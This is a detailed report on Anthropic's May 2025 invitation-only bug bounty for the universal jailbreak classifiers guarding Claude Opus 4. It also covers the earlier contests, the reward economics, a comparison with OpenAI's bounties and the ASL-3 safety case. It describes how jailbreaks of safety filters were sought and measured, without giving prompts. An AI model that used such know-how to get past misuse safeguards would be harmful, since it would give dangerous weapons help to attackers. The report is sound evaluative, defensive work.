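# Anthropic's May 2025 bug bounty for its ASL-3 safeguards

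## Universal jailbreaks, ASL-3 and the trials of 2024 and early 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, invited outside researchers to attack a set of unreleased filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company offered up to $25,000 for a reliable way past them. It ran this bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in a system, with HackerOne, a firm that manages such programmes. Days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safety rules.

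The May 2025 bug bounty was the third contest of this kind in under a year. Nobody fully beat Anthropic's filters in the first. In the second, four entrants got an answer to every question, but only one of them did it with a universal jailbreak, the kind of attack that worried Anthropic most.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding new jailbreaks. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, conceded in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent".

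A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works consistently across most or all questions in a forbidden domain, whereas many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the filters, describes a universal jailbreak as turning the model into one with no safeguards.

Anthropic is concerned with this kind of jailbreak because it assumes the attacker is a novice. A novice cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and building a weapon takes many steps, so help with one or two of them is of little use. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company expects such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Experts it consulted, including some from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, described processes that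 demand skill, often fail and tend to have bottlenecks. For that reason, the company explains in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did not design the filters to block every isolated, commonly available fact.

Sharma and colleagues use a toy model to show why partial protection might still help a lot. They imagine a process with fifty steps, all of which must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success at each step with advice from a helpful-only model (a version without safeguards), and a 50% chance with advice half as detailed. An attacker who gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest averages 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step. They estimate that this reduces the chance of completing all fifty steps about 100,000-fold. Real steps are not independent, and a novice who gets stuck can ask again, so the researchers offer the number only as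 an illustration.

The assumption about time is the weak point. Anthropic admits that a novice might extract a good plan in one short session and then carry it out without the model. It was unsure how likely this was and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. If such cases matter, a jailbreak that answers only three questions could also be dangerous, and a contest for universal jailbreaks would miss it.

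### What ASL-3 asks for

Anthropic built the filters to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, which commits it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy pairs levels of capability with levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The version in force when Opus 4 launched, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), sets one threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. ASL-3 applies once a model crosses that threshold or Anthropic cannot rule out that it has. It requires protection against theft of the model and, under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, against misuse by its users.

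The Deployment Standard requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Under it Anthropic must:

- map the threats;
- build several layers of defence;
- test them by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses;
- fix breaches quickly;
- monitor how the system performs;
- control what trusted users can reach;
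- cover copies of the model that run on other companies' platforms.

A bounty bears most directly on the requirements for red-teaming and for fixing vulnerabilities. The red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently. Anthropic set no number of hours or pass mark for this, saying that the right mark depends on how well it can monitor and patch. The lower tier, ASL-2, already called for a bounty on universal jailbreaks, and ASL-3 added the requirement about what the testing must show.

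Anthropic took that demand to mean finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them, and acknowledged that others could read it as requiring much more. It defends this reading by saying that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it wrote the standard, and that it aimed to end that. This is a modest reading of "robust", and under the policy Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met the standard. The policy's wording has since changed, and Anthropic (2026) lists a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, from 24 February 2026.

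### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic chose a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers as its main defense. These models check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block content forbidden by a written list of principles.

Sharma and colleagues start with a list, called the "constitution", of kinds of content to block, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry. Adding training data generated from the allowed kinds improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%.

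Next, a helpful-only model writes questions in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers remove any refusals, then expand the remaining data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary queries from contractors so that the classifiers learn to recognize harmless use. Because the examples are generated from a written list, the team can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new data.

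They use the data to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it asks for forbidden content or looks like an attempt to get round the second filter. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and once the estimate passes a threshold the answer stops. For an answer of $T$ tokens, where $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, training minimises

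$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$, and serves as a regulariser. The sum penalises the classifier at every token for a wrong guess about the whole output, which rewards it for recognising harm early. This matters because the system cannot take back text that the user has already seen. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the cut-off came too late in 1.17% of attempts.

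The figures people usually quote for Constitutional Classifiers describe an early system trained only on chemical weapons. Anthropic's researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by machine and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased the computing required by 23.7%. Chemists would have noticed a larger effect, since Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

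Both the share of traffic flagged and the computing overhead have since fallen substantially. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that system's computing overhead at roughly 1%.

### The bounty of August 2024

Machine-made attacks recombine known tricks, whereas a person can study a filter and adapt. On 8 August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty to find out what people could do. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that the company had not yet deployed.

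Anthropic received 800 applications, used an earlier Claude model to score most of them on effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Over two months, these people tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, to answer ten CBRN questions. Their effort is usually given as more than 3,000 hours, which is the low end of an estimate from usage logs. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but it may be too high because it relies on participants' self-reported hours.

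A jailbroken model can produce text that looks dangerous but is useless, so Anthropic used rubric grading, which scores an answer by how many of the expected details it contains. A helpful-only model first answers the forbidden question several times, and a language model turns the details that recur in its answers into a checklist. A grader then counts how many of those details appear in the contestant's answer. In this contest, an answer passed if it scored at least half the average of the helpful-only model's answers. Contestants learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once.

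Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with more than half the detail a helpful-only model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no single report cleared more than five questions, and the best contestant cleared six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because payouts rose with the number of questions answered. One report appeared to succeed completely, but an investigation traced this to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Although the classifier had worked, a real attacker could still have benefited from the error.

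The grading made the filters look weaker than they were, because many of the best-scoring answers used the right technical terms without giving instructions that anyone could follow. But contestants got paid as soon as they reached half detail and had no reason to go further, so they may have missed stronger attacks.

A larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too high for a commercial product. The result shows that classifiers of this type can hold off a couple of hundred motivated attackers when there is little limit on how many harmless requests they refuse. This was encouraging as research, but nobody had yet tried to break the improved classifiers, which had tolerable refusal rates.

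### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and let anyone attack it. The challenge had eight questions, all on chemical weapons, and contestants could see immediately from an automatic grader whether they had passed. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

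Some 13,960 people tried the demo, and 339 got past the first question. Anthropic counts the 339 as serious contestants and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. The Decoder (2025) reported the first success on 9 February, citing the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, who added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the end of the demo, four entrants had cleared all eight levels.

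Of the four entrants, only the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova had a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic called another entrant's jailbreak borderline, because the entrant had to feed in parts of the previous answer and rework the approach for some other questions. The remaining two got through with several separate jailbreaks, as HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms. Anthropic paid both advertised prizes and also paid the two entrants who had won neither, for a total of $55,000.

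Anthropic estimated that each of the four entrants needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. Even after an entrant had seven answers, getting the eighth took at least three hours. The company later used 50 hours as a rough figure for how long a skilled attacker needs to develop a high-quality universal jailbreak. The evidence for that figure is thin, because the average covers only four entrants, three of whom did not have a clearly universal jailbreak.

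Anthropic also argues that the jailbreaks damaged the model's answers, because the helpful-only model scored "consistently much higher" on the rubrics. It did on most questions, including the sixth, where passing jailbreaks averaged 6.0 points against the helpful-only model's 9.6. But on the second question the jailbreaks scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4, and contestants generally moved on as soon as they passed, so part of the gap reflects the contest's rules. The setting also helped attackers by giving them a grader, which a real weapon-maker would not have, and by leaving the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service Anthropic would have tried to patch them.

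### Why a new model needed a new test

By the spring of 2025, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's filters and had found a single clear universal jailbreak, but none of this testing used the filters that would guard Anthropic's next model. These production classifiers were smaller, to save computing, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are consistently more robust. Anthropic had also set the production classifiers to refuse fewer innocent requests, which, other things being equal, lets more attacks through.

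The subject had also changed. The February filters covered chemical weapons, while the production filters at first covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's account of the launch. This mattered because success depended heavily on the question. In the 2024 bounty, four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions and more than thirty on the easiest, and nobody could know in advance how hard a new set of biology questions would be.

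## The May 2025 bounty: what was tested, by whom and for what reward

Anthropic opened the new classifiers to outside testing on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) asked researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in "safety classifiers that we haven't yet deployed publicly" by 18 May. TestingCatalog's *New Claude Neptune model undergoes red team review at Anthropic* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's 14 May social media post launching the programme.

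Anthropic again partnered with HackerOne. It started with researchers from the 2024 bounty and let newcomers apply for an invitation if they were experienced red-teamers or could show they had already found jailbreaks in language models. Only the people it selected received detailed instructions.

The 2024 researchers seem to have had a head start. Anthropic wrote that it had already "kicked off" the programme with them, while applications from newcomers opened on the day of the announcement. Newcomers therefore had at most five days, minus the time Anthropic took to vet their applications.

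### Unreleased filters on a public model

Testers attacked the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already public. *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025), published in Fortune on 6 March, described an outside firm's audit of the model. In May, Anthropic called it "our most recent model" and said it did not need ASL-3 protections. The company was preparing the classifiers for later models.

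The only model Anthropic named in the bounty's terms was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already been released. Summaries of the bounty often get this wrong. *Anthropic launches bug bounty program to strengthen AI safety defenses*, on joshuaberkowitz.us, says testers get early access to "the unreleased Claude 3.7 Sonnet model". This is an easy mistake, because Anthropic offered "early access" and mentioned an "unreleased system" in the same paragraph as the model's name. TestingCatalog inferred that the bounty was a test of safeguards for a model code-named Claude Neptune, which it had noticed in Anthropic's developer tools, along with a red-teaming exercise due to end on 18 May. Anthropic may well have been testing such a model at the same time.

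Anthropic did not explain the choice, but caution is one likely reason. A tester who got past the filters would get answers from a model that the company had already judged fit for release with weaker safeguards. Giving outsiders Opus 4 before anyone knew whether the filters worked would have been riskier, and it would have revealed an unannounced product.

A jailbreak found on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably relevant to a stronger model too, because the classifiers are separate from Claude. If they fail to recognise a disguised request, they will probably still fail when Anthropic uses them with a different model.

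Failed attacks are harder to draw conclusions from. An attacker has to disguise a request well enough to fool the filters while leaving Claude able to understand it, and a stronger model can understand more disguises. In its automated tests, Anthropic discarded machine-made attacks that were too complex for a helpful-only model to answer. It would presumably have kept some of them if that model had been more capable.

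The bounty was a good way to find weaknesses in the filters, but it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it could not show that Opus 4 would be safe with them. Claude is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester might have failed because 3.7 Sonnet refused rather than because the filters blocked the attempt. And a jailbreak that extracted vague or partly correct answers from 3.7 Sonnet might have extracted better ones from Opus 4. The programme that replaced the bounty on 22 May used Opus 4.

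### What counted as a win

Anthropic offered its rewards for "verified universal jailbreaks" that people could exploit to misuse Claude on CBRN topics. It did not publish how many questions a tester had to get answered or how much detail an answer needed. For the two earlier contests, it had disclosed the number of questions, ten in one and eight in the other.

Testers in the bounty probably faced biology questions, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. The announcement covers CBRN as a whole, but the production filters at first covered only biological weapons. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic defined the ASL-3 "uses of concern" as those that elicit information about biological threats.

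The bounty's narrow scope followed from what Anthropic had promised. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it wrote that its ASL-3 deployment measures do not aim to address problems unrelated to CBRN or to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. A tester who found a way to get one dangerous answer, or any number of answers about hacking, had not defeated any protection that Anthropic claimed to provide under ASL-3.

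### What a jailbreak was worth

The announcement offered up to $25,000, compared with Anthropic's maximum of $15,000 in August 2024. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with larger payments for more universal and higher-quality jailbreaks. The report does not explain the extra $1,000, but the range may be for the continuing programme that began on 22 May, since the report describes a bounty that Anthropic was still running.

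Paying for quality gives testers a reason to keep improving an answer after it passes, which the earlier contests did not.

Anthropic defends the size of the reward by calculating that a $26,000 payment comes to $520 an hour, based on its rough estimate that a high-quality universal jailbreak takes 50 hours.

That is good pay only for someone certain to succeed. In February, four of 339 serious contestants, or about 1.2%, cleared every question. If testers in May had the same odds and Anthropic paid only the top prize, the average entrant could expect 4/339 × $26,000, or about $307. The February contestants spent roughly 11 hours each, so that is about $28 an hour. If only the one team with a clearly universal jailbreak counts, the expected prize falls to $77, or about $7 an hour.

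The February odds are only illustrative. Anyone could enter that challenge, whereas Anthropic chose the May testers for their skill, and some had practised on an earlier version of the classifiers. That should have improved their chances, but they had less time and faced an updated system with different questions. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic would pay the full amount to everyone who succeeded, even if two people reported the same trick. Anthropic's rules on duplicates are not public.

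Still, few skilled people would give up paid work for a small chance at one large prize. Partial payments quickly raise the expected reward. A one-in-five chance of the $1,500 minimum is worth $300 on average, almost as much as a chance at the maximum at the February odds. Anthropic has not published what earned the minimum, but presumably it was a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions or gave poorer answers.

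In the 2024 bounty, Anthropic paid out $95,000 although nobody found a universal jailbreak. That comes to about $20 an hour, based on the central estimate of the time people spent. The payments also benefit Anthropic, because it can patch a partial break before anyone turns it into a complete one.

Testers could be useful even if they earned nothing, because Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers, which look for jailbreaks in past conversations, on the systems used for its bounties. Everyone on those systems is there to attack them, so the company could check how many successful attackers the classifiers caught.

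Hourly pay matters to someone deciding whether to start looking for a universal jailbreak, but someone who already has one will care more about what other buyers would pay. Anthropic acknowledges that its programme could become less effective if jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere. It planned to look for black markets and track the number of active red-teamers, and suggested that it might raise rewards or recruit more widely if the bounty fell short. But it gave no market price, so outsiders cannot tell whether $26,000 was enough.

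### Five days, by invitation

The bounty's most obvious weakness is that it was so short. By Anthropic's own estimate of fifty hours of work, a skilled newcomer who started on the morning of the announcement would have had to work ten hours a day for five days, weekend included, and would have struggled to finish in time. A lack of successful reports from newcomers would therefore have been weak evidence that the filters were sound. The bounty makes more sense as a last check, mainly by people who already knew the system, on filters that were due to go live the following week.

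*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the May round was open for only about a week. It criticises the AI safety bounties run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as too narrow. It argues for a lower bar for entry, published examples of accepted and rejected reports, and rewards for any jailbreak that gives substantial help with CBRN weapons, even if it works only once.

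The argument for rewarding one-off jailbreaks is that a terrorist group needs only one successful attempt. That argument holds only if a single session with the model can provide enough help, but Anthropic assumes that a novice needs help over weeks or months.

Anthropic has less of an excuse for disclosing so little about what it accepts. Without helping an attacker, it could have published how many reports it received and accepted and what it paid for each level of success, though it could hardly publish working attacks or the weapons questions. Testers would then have known what was worth their time and whether the company paid fairly.

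Anthropic said that limiting the bounty to invited participants allowed it to "respond to submissions with timely feedback". Testers do rely heavily on feedback. In the February challenge, according to Anthropic, they needed at least 40 rounds of it from the automatic grader to pass the sixth question. However, that grader had served hundreds of people in a public contest, so the need for feedback does not by itself justify restricting entry. A better reason for the restriction is that people at Anthropic still had to judge whether a jailbreak was universal, and a large number of weak reports in the week before a launch could have made the good ones hard to find.

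### How OpenAI's bounties compare

Two months later, OpenAI used a similar format to test ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for its user. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered $25,000 and restricted entry to people OpenAI invited or whose applications it accepted.

OpenAI published more of its rules. To win the top prize, a tester had to be the first to get answers to all ten questions with one prompt, starting from a clean chat. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards at its discretion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards that September and added a rule that the prompt must not trigger moderation. These terms are clearer than Anthropic's, but they don't guarantee a reward for whoever comes second. OpenAI also required a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt,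 answer, finding and message. Anthropic did not mention one in its May announcement, although the Effective Altruism Forum post reports that Anthropic's later programme requires one.

The two companies also tested at different times. OpenAI had already released both products, so any flaws testers found were already in the products customers were using. Anthropic's testers could find flaws before release, but only with a substitute model behind the filters.

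OpenAI later allowed more time for testing. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications on 23 April 2026 with five questions instead of ten, and testing ran until 27 July. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The company's public safety bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI instead invites researchers to apply to private campaigns on biological risk.

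### What Anthropic did not publish

For the 2024 bounty, Anthropic published the number of active participants, an estimate of their hours and the number of questions. It does not appear to have published any of these figures for May 2025. It is also not public how many of the 2024 testers returned, how many newcomers Anthropic accepted, how many reports participants submitted or how much Anthropic paid in total.

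*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's TIME article from the day Opus 4 launched, reports one payment. A spokesperson said the company's bounty programme had so far turned up one universal jailbreak. Anthropic had patched it and paid the finder $25,000. Perrigo does not say which round this was, but the sum matches the May maximum and exceeds the top prizes of the earlier contests.

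The most important missing figure is the number of hours the testers worked. One universal jailbreak in 5,000 hours of skilled work would suggest that the filters were much harder to beat than one in 100 hours would.

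## How the findings were used at the launch of Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but under its policy it was enough that it could not rule out the need. Anthropic called the step a precaution and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested at the same time, stayed under ASL-2.

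### Why Anthropic could not rule out the need

Much of the doubt came from an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous planning task. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

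In the system card, which sets out a new model's test results, Anthropic reports average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The average score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the control group's. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 times and significantly higher at five times or more.

Opus 4 was therefore only just within the acceptable range. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8, and an average over so few people can easily move that far by chance. Deloitte's experts also reported substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model needs ASL-3. Other results were more reassuring. Every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors, and Opus 4 beat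 human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

Three weeks later, two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, examined this evidence in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025). They criticized Anthropic for not explaining where its thresholds come from, and pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. They still found the precaution largely justified, because the available tests could not rule out the danger.

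Anthropic had planned for ASL-3 before it had these results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to prepare before the protections were required and to start learning from its mistakes. This is why it had classifiers ready for a bounty while it was still unsure whether the model needed them.

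### What the bounty contributed

A launch under ASL-3 requires a written case that the safeguards meet the Deployment Standard. Anthropic's case cited the bounty for two purposes. It was part of the red-teaming evidence before release and a way to detect new jailbreaks afterward, because it gives people who find one a reason to report it instead of posting or selling it. Anthropic had planned the second purpose since October 2024, when it named the bounty and its monitoring classifiers as the two ways it might detect a new jailbreak. From launch day, Anthropic also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public sites.

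The safeguards report covers the findings in three sentences. Anthropic wrote that the bounty and other red-teaming had revealed several ways to extract information about the misuse the safeguards were meant to prevent. It said the answers were usually much worse and less complete than those from a model without safeguards, "but this has varied", and that it had identified effective fixes for the weaknesses.

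Anthropic did not say how many of these findings came from the bounty rather than from its staff and other testers, so the bounty may have produced most of the methods or just one. The only finding Anthropic has attributed to a bounty is the universal jailbreak it told Perrigo it had patched, and it is uncertain which round that came from. For the other findings, Anthropic claimed only that effective remediations were available, not that they were running on launch day.

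The word "most" is also not very reassuring, because a novice needs only one jailbreak that works well. The exceptions therefore matter more than the typical case, and Anthropic did not say how good the best answers were.

### Testing the release candidate

Alongside these findings, Anthropic reported automated tests of the release candidate, the version of the classifiers it was preparing to launch. One test replayed only those attacks from an earlier bounty that had drawn out at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The previous system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, which cut the share that got through by about three quarters, even though the production classifiers were smaller and refused less.

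At a 1.7% failure rate, someone picking attacks at random from that set would still get through about once in 59 tries. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company removes users who consistently try to jailbreak the model, which makes such repeated attempts harder.

A bigger limitation is that the old attacks were written to beat a different system, so they may not show how well the safeguards would hold up against a real attacker who adapts to the current one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), an example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, includes the condition that the developer does not train on its red team's queries except to patch weaknesses. Otherwise the safeguards may learn little beyond the testers' habits. Anthropic did not say whether the release candidate had been trained on attacks from the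 earlier bounty. If it had, the 98.3% figure probably overstates the safeguards' strength.

In another test, Anthropic made 10,000 examples by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The classifiers also blocked all the material from an internal uplift trial. They blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of biology questions, but both sets exclude the most hazardous material, so Anthropic did not want the classifiers to block everything in them.

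### What Anthropic could fix in four days

The bounty was due to end on Sunday 18 May, and Opus 4 launched four days later, on Thursday 22 May. Whether Anthropic had time to act on a late report before the launch depends on how quickly it can retrain its classifiers.

The main method is to have a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak and then train a new classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 bounty. It generated variations on the earlier half of the prompts, trained a classifier on those variations, and tested it on the later half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

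Splitting the attacks by date was sensible because it mimics a defender who has seen only past attacks. But both halves came from the same contest, with the same questions and many of the same people, so the later attacks were probably similar to the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the method works less well on unfamiliar attacks. The method also led the classifiers to wrongly flag 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%.

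Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. At that pace, Anthropic could have retrained and tested its filters many times between the end of the bounty on Sunday and the launch on Thursday. It could probably have fixed a jailbreak reported on the last day by launch if the jailbreak resembled known ones, and it had eight days to fix one reported on the first day.

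Anthropic could not have expected to fix a new kind of attack in the four days before launch. It allowed weeks to months for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness. It estimated one to ten days for adjustments to the classifiers, so even some routine fixes would have overrun. Four days also left hardly any time for outsiders to attack the repaired system, and a patch that stops the reported version of a jailbreak may not stop the attacker's next version. Participants in the continuing bounty would have been the first people to test late fixes, when Opus 4 was already public.

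### A trial with a jailbroken model

Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice, which is an unusual check. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming for typically stopping once harmful text appears, without checking what people could have done with an ordinary web search. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, lists Anthropic as the only one with a human uplift trial.

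For this trial, Anthropic recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

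Anthropic found no statistically significant difference in performance between the group with the jailbreak and the group with only the internet. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak badly damages the model's answers, but warned against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same.

Groups of eight are too small to show that the jailbreak was useless. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, the most generous reading of the "± 13%" in the Opus 4 trial. The standard error of the difference between two groups of eight is then

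$$13 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8}} = 6.5 \text{ points}$$

and two groups must differ by about 14 points before the result counts as significant. A jailbreak that truly raised scores from 25% to 35% would fall short of that about seven times in ten. Even one that helped as much as an unguarded Sonnet 4 did in the other trial, by 17 points, would go unnoticed about a third of the time.

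The gap between the jailbreak group and the helpful-only group is better evidence, since it was large enough to show up despite the small sample. So this jailbreak probably made the model much less useful. It is unclear how much help remained, and technical problems make this even harder to judge. Participants had trouble accessing the model and the jailbreak tool, and Anthropic gave them an extra day to compensate. The extra day may have raised their scores, while the trouble with the tool may have lowered them.

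### The argument that the safeguards suffice

Anthropic's case centres on one scenario, in which a novice finds a universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search and uses it for weeks to get help with a weapon. Before classifiers, this would have been easy. Anthropic gave several reasons to think it no longer was:

- Skilled people have found very few universal jailbreaks of the classifiers, and all seem to have weakened the model's answers.
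- The filters cover a narrow set of topics, so few people have a reason to break them, and legitimate researchers can apply for an exemption.
- The bounty, further red-teaming and hired firms that watch public forums and black markets should reveal a jailbreak soon after it appears.
- Retraining should then close it quickly, and often closes related ones too.

Based on this, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic thus acknowledged that the filters would sometimes fail, but it published no calculation behind the forecast. As of February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreak having become public, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

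The timing of those days matters as well as their number. A novice who needed help for weeks would keep losing access if a jailbreak worked for only a day at a time, but might get everything they needed if it worked for ten weeks in a row, even though the yearly total would still fit the forecast.

Anthropic also considered attackers who find a universal jailbreak themselves or buy one. It thought both unlikely, in large part because of the bounty. An attacker working alone would have to find the jailbreak well before the many other people looking for one, including those hoping for a reward. A seller would have to avoid every buyer who might pass it to Anthropic for the bounty. This reasoning is plausible as long as the bounty attracts enough skilled people and pays enough to compete. The remaining scenarios, which Anthropic also judged unlikely, involve stolen model weights, abuse of a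 trusted user's exemption, and harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help.

### Calling a system robust without a pass mark

Anthropic described its interpretation of "robust" as "largely qualitative". It argued, correctly, that nobody has solid real-world statistics for calculating the chance of an AI-assisted attack. But without a number, it is hard to say what result would have led the company to conclude that its safeguards had failed.

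*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* takes a different approach, in which the developer picks a maximum acceptable risk, uses cautious expert estimates to turn its test results into a level of risk, and checks that this stays below the maximum. The estimates might well be wrong, but critics could dispute them one at a time, and everyone would know in advance what counted as failure. Anthropic came closest to this with its forecast, but it said only that it would "consider costly remediations" if the forecast was badly wrong.

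Outsiders also have only a redacted version of the safeguards report. Anthropic removed proprietary information, preliminary analyses and material that could help attackers. It also withholds the details for two of the seven criteria in the Deployment Standard, which cover threat modelling and other companies' platforms. Anthropic has good reason to keep the threats secret, because a list of the most promising routes to a weapon would be dangerous to publish. That danger does not explain why it gave no figures for how long people had attacked the release candidate. Ho and Berg similarly doubt that dangerous information explains all the omissions about the capability tests, and say that readers can do little more than trust the company.

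That trust matters because the people who decided that the safeguards were good enough also had a product to launch. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, before going ahead. Anthropic could consult outside experts before deciding but did not have to. The yearly outside review checked whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. As Perrigo noted, breaking the policy carried no external penalty.

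Anthropic's conflict of interest is less of a concern for its decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4 than for its finding that those protections met the standard. The protections cost money and annoy some customers, and Anthropic could have justified launching under ASL-2 by citing its main trial, which narrowly favored the more permissive option. But finding that the protections fell short of the standard could have delayed the launch.

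Anthropic could also change the standard itself. On 14 May, the day it announced the bounty, it narrowed the part of ASL-3 that deals with theft of the model. That part had previously excluded only a smaller group of sophisticated insiders, and it now excluded all of them. The change did not affect jailbreaks, but it came eight days before the company declared it had met ASL-3. In April 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

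## The bounty programme from May 2025 to December 2026

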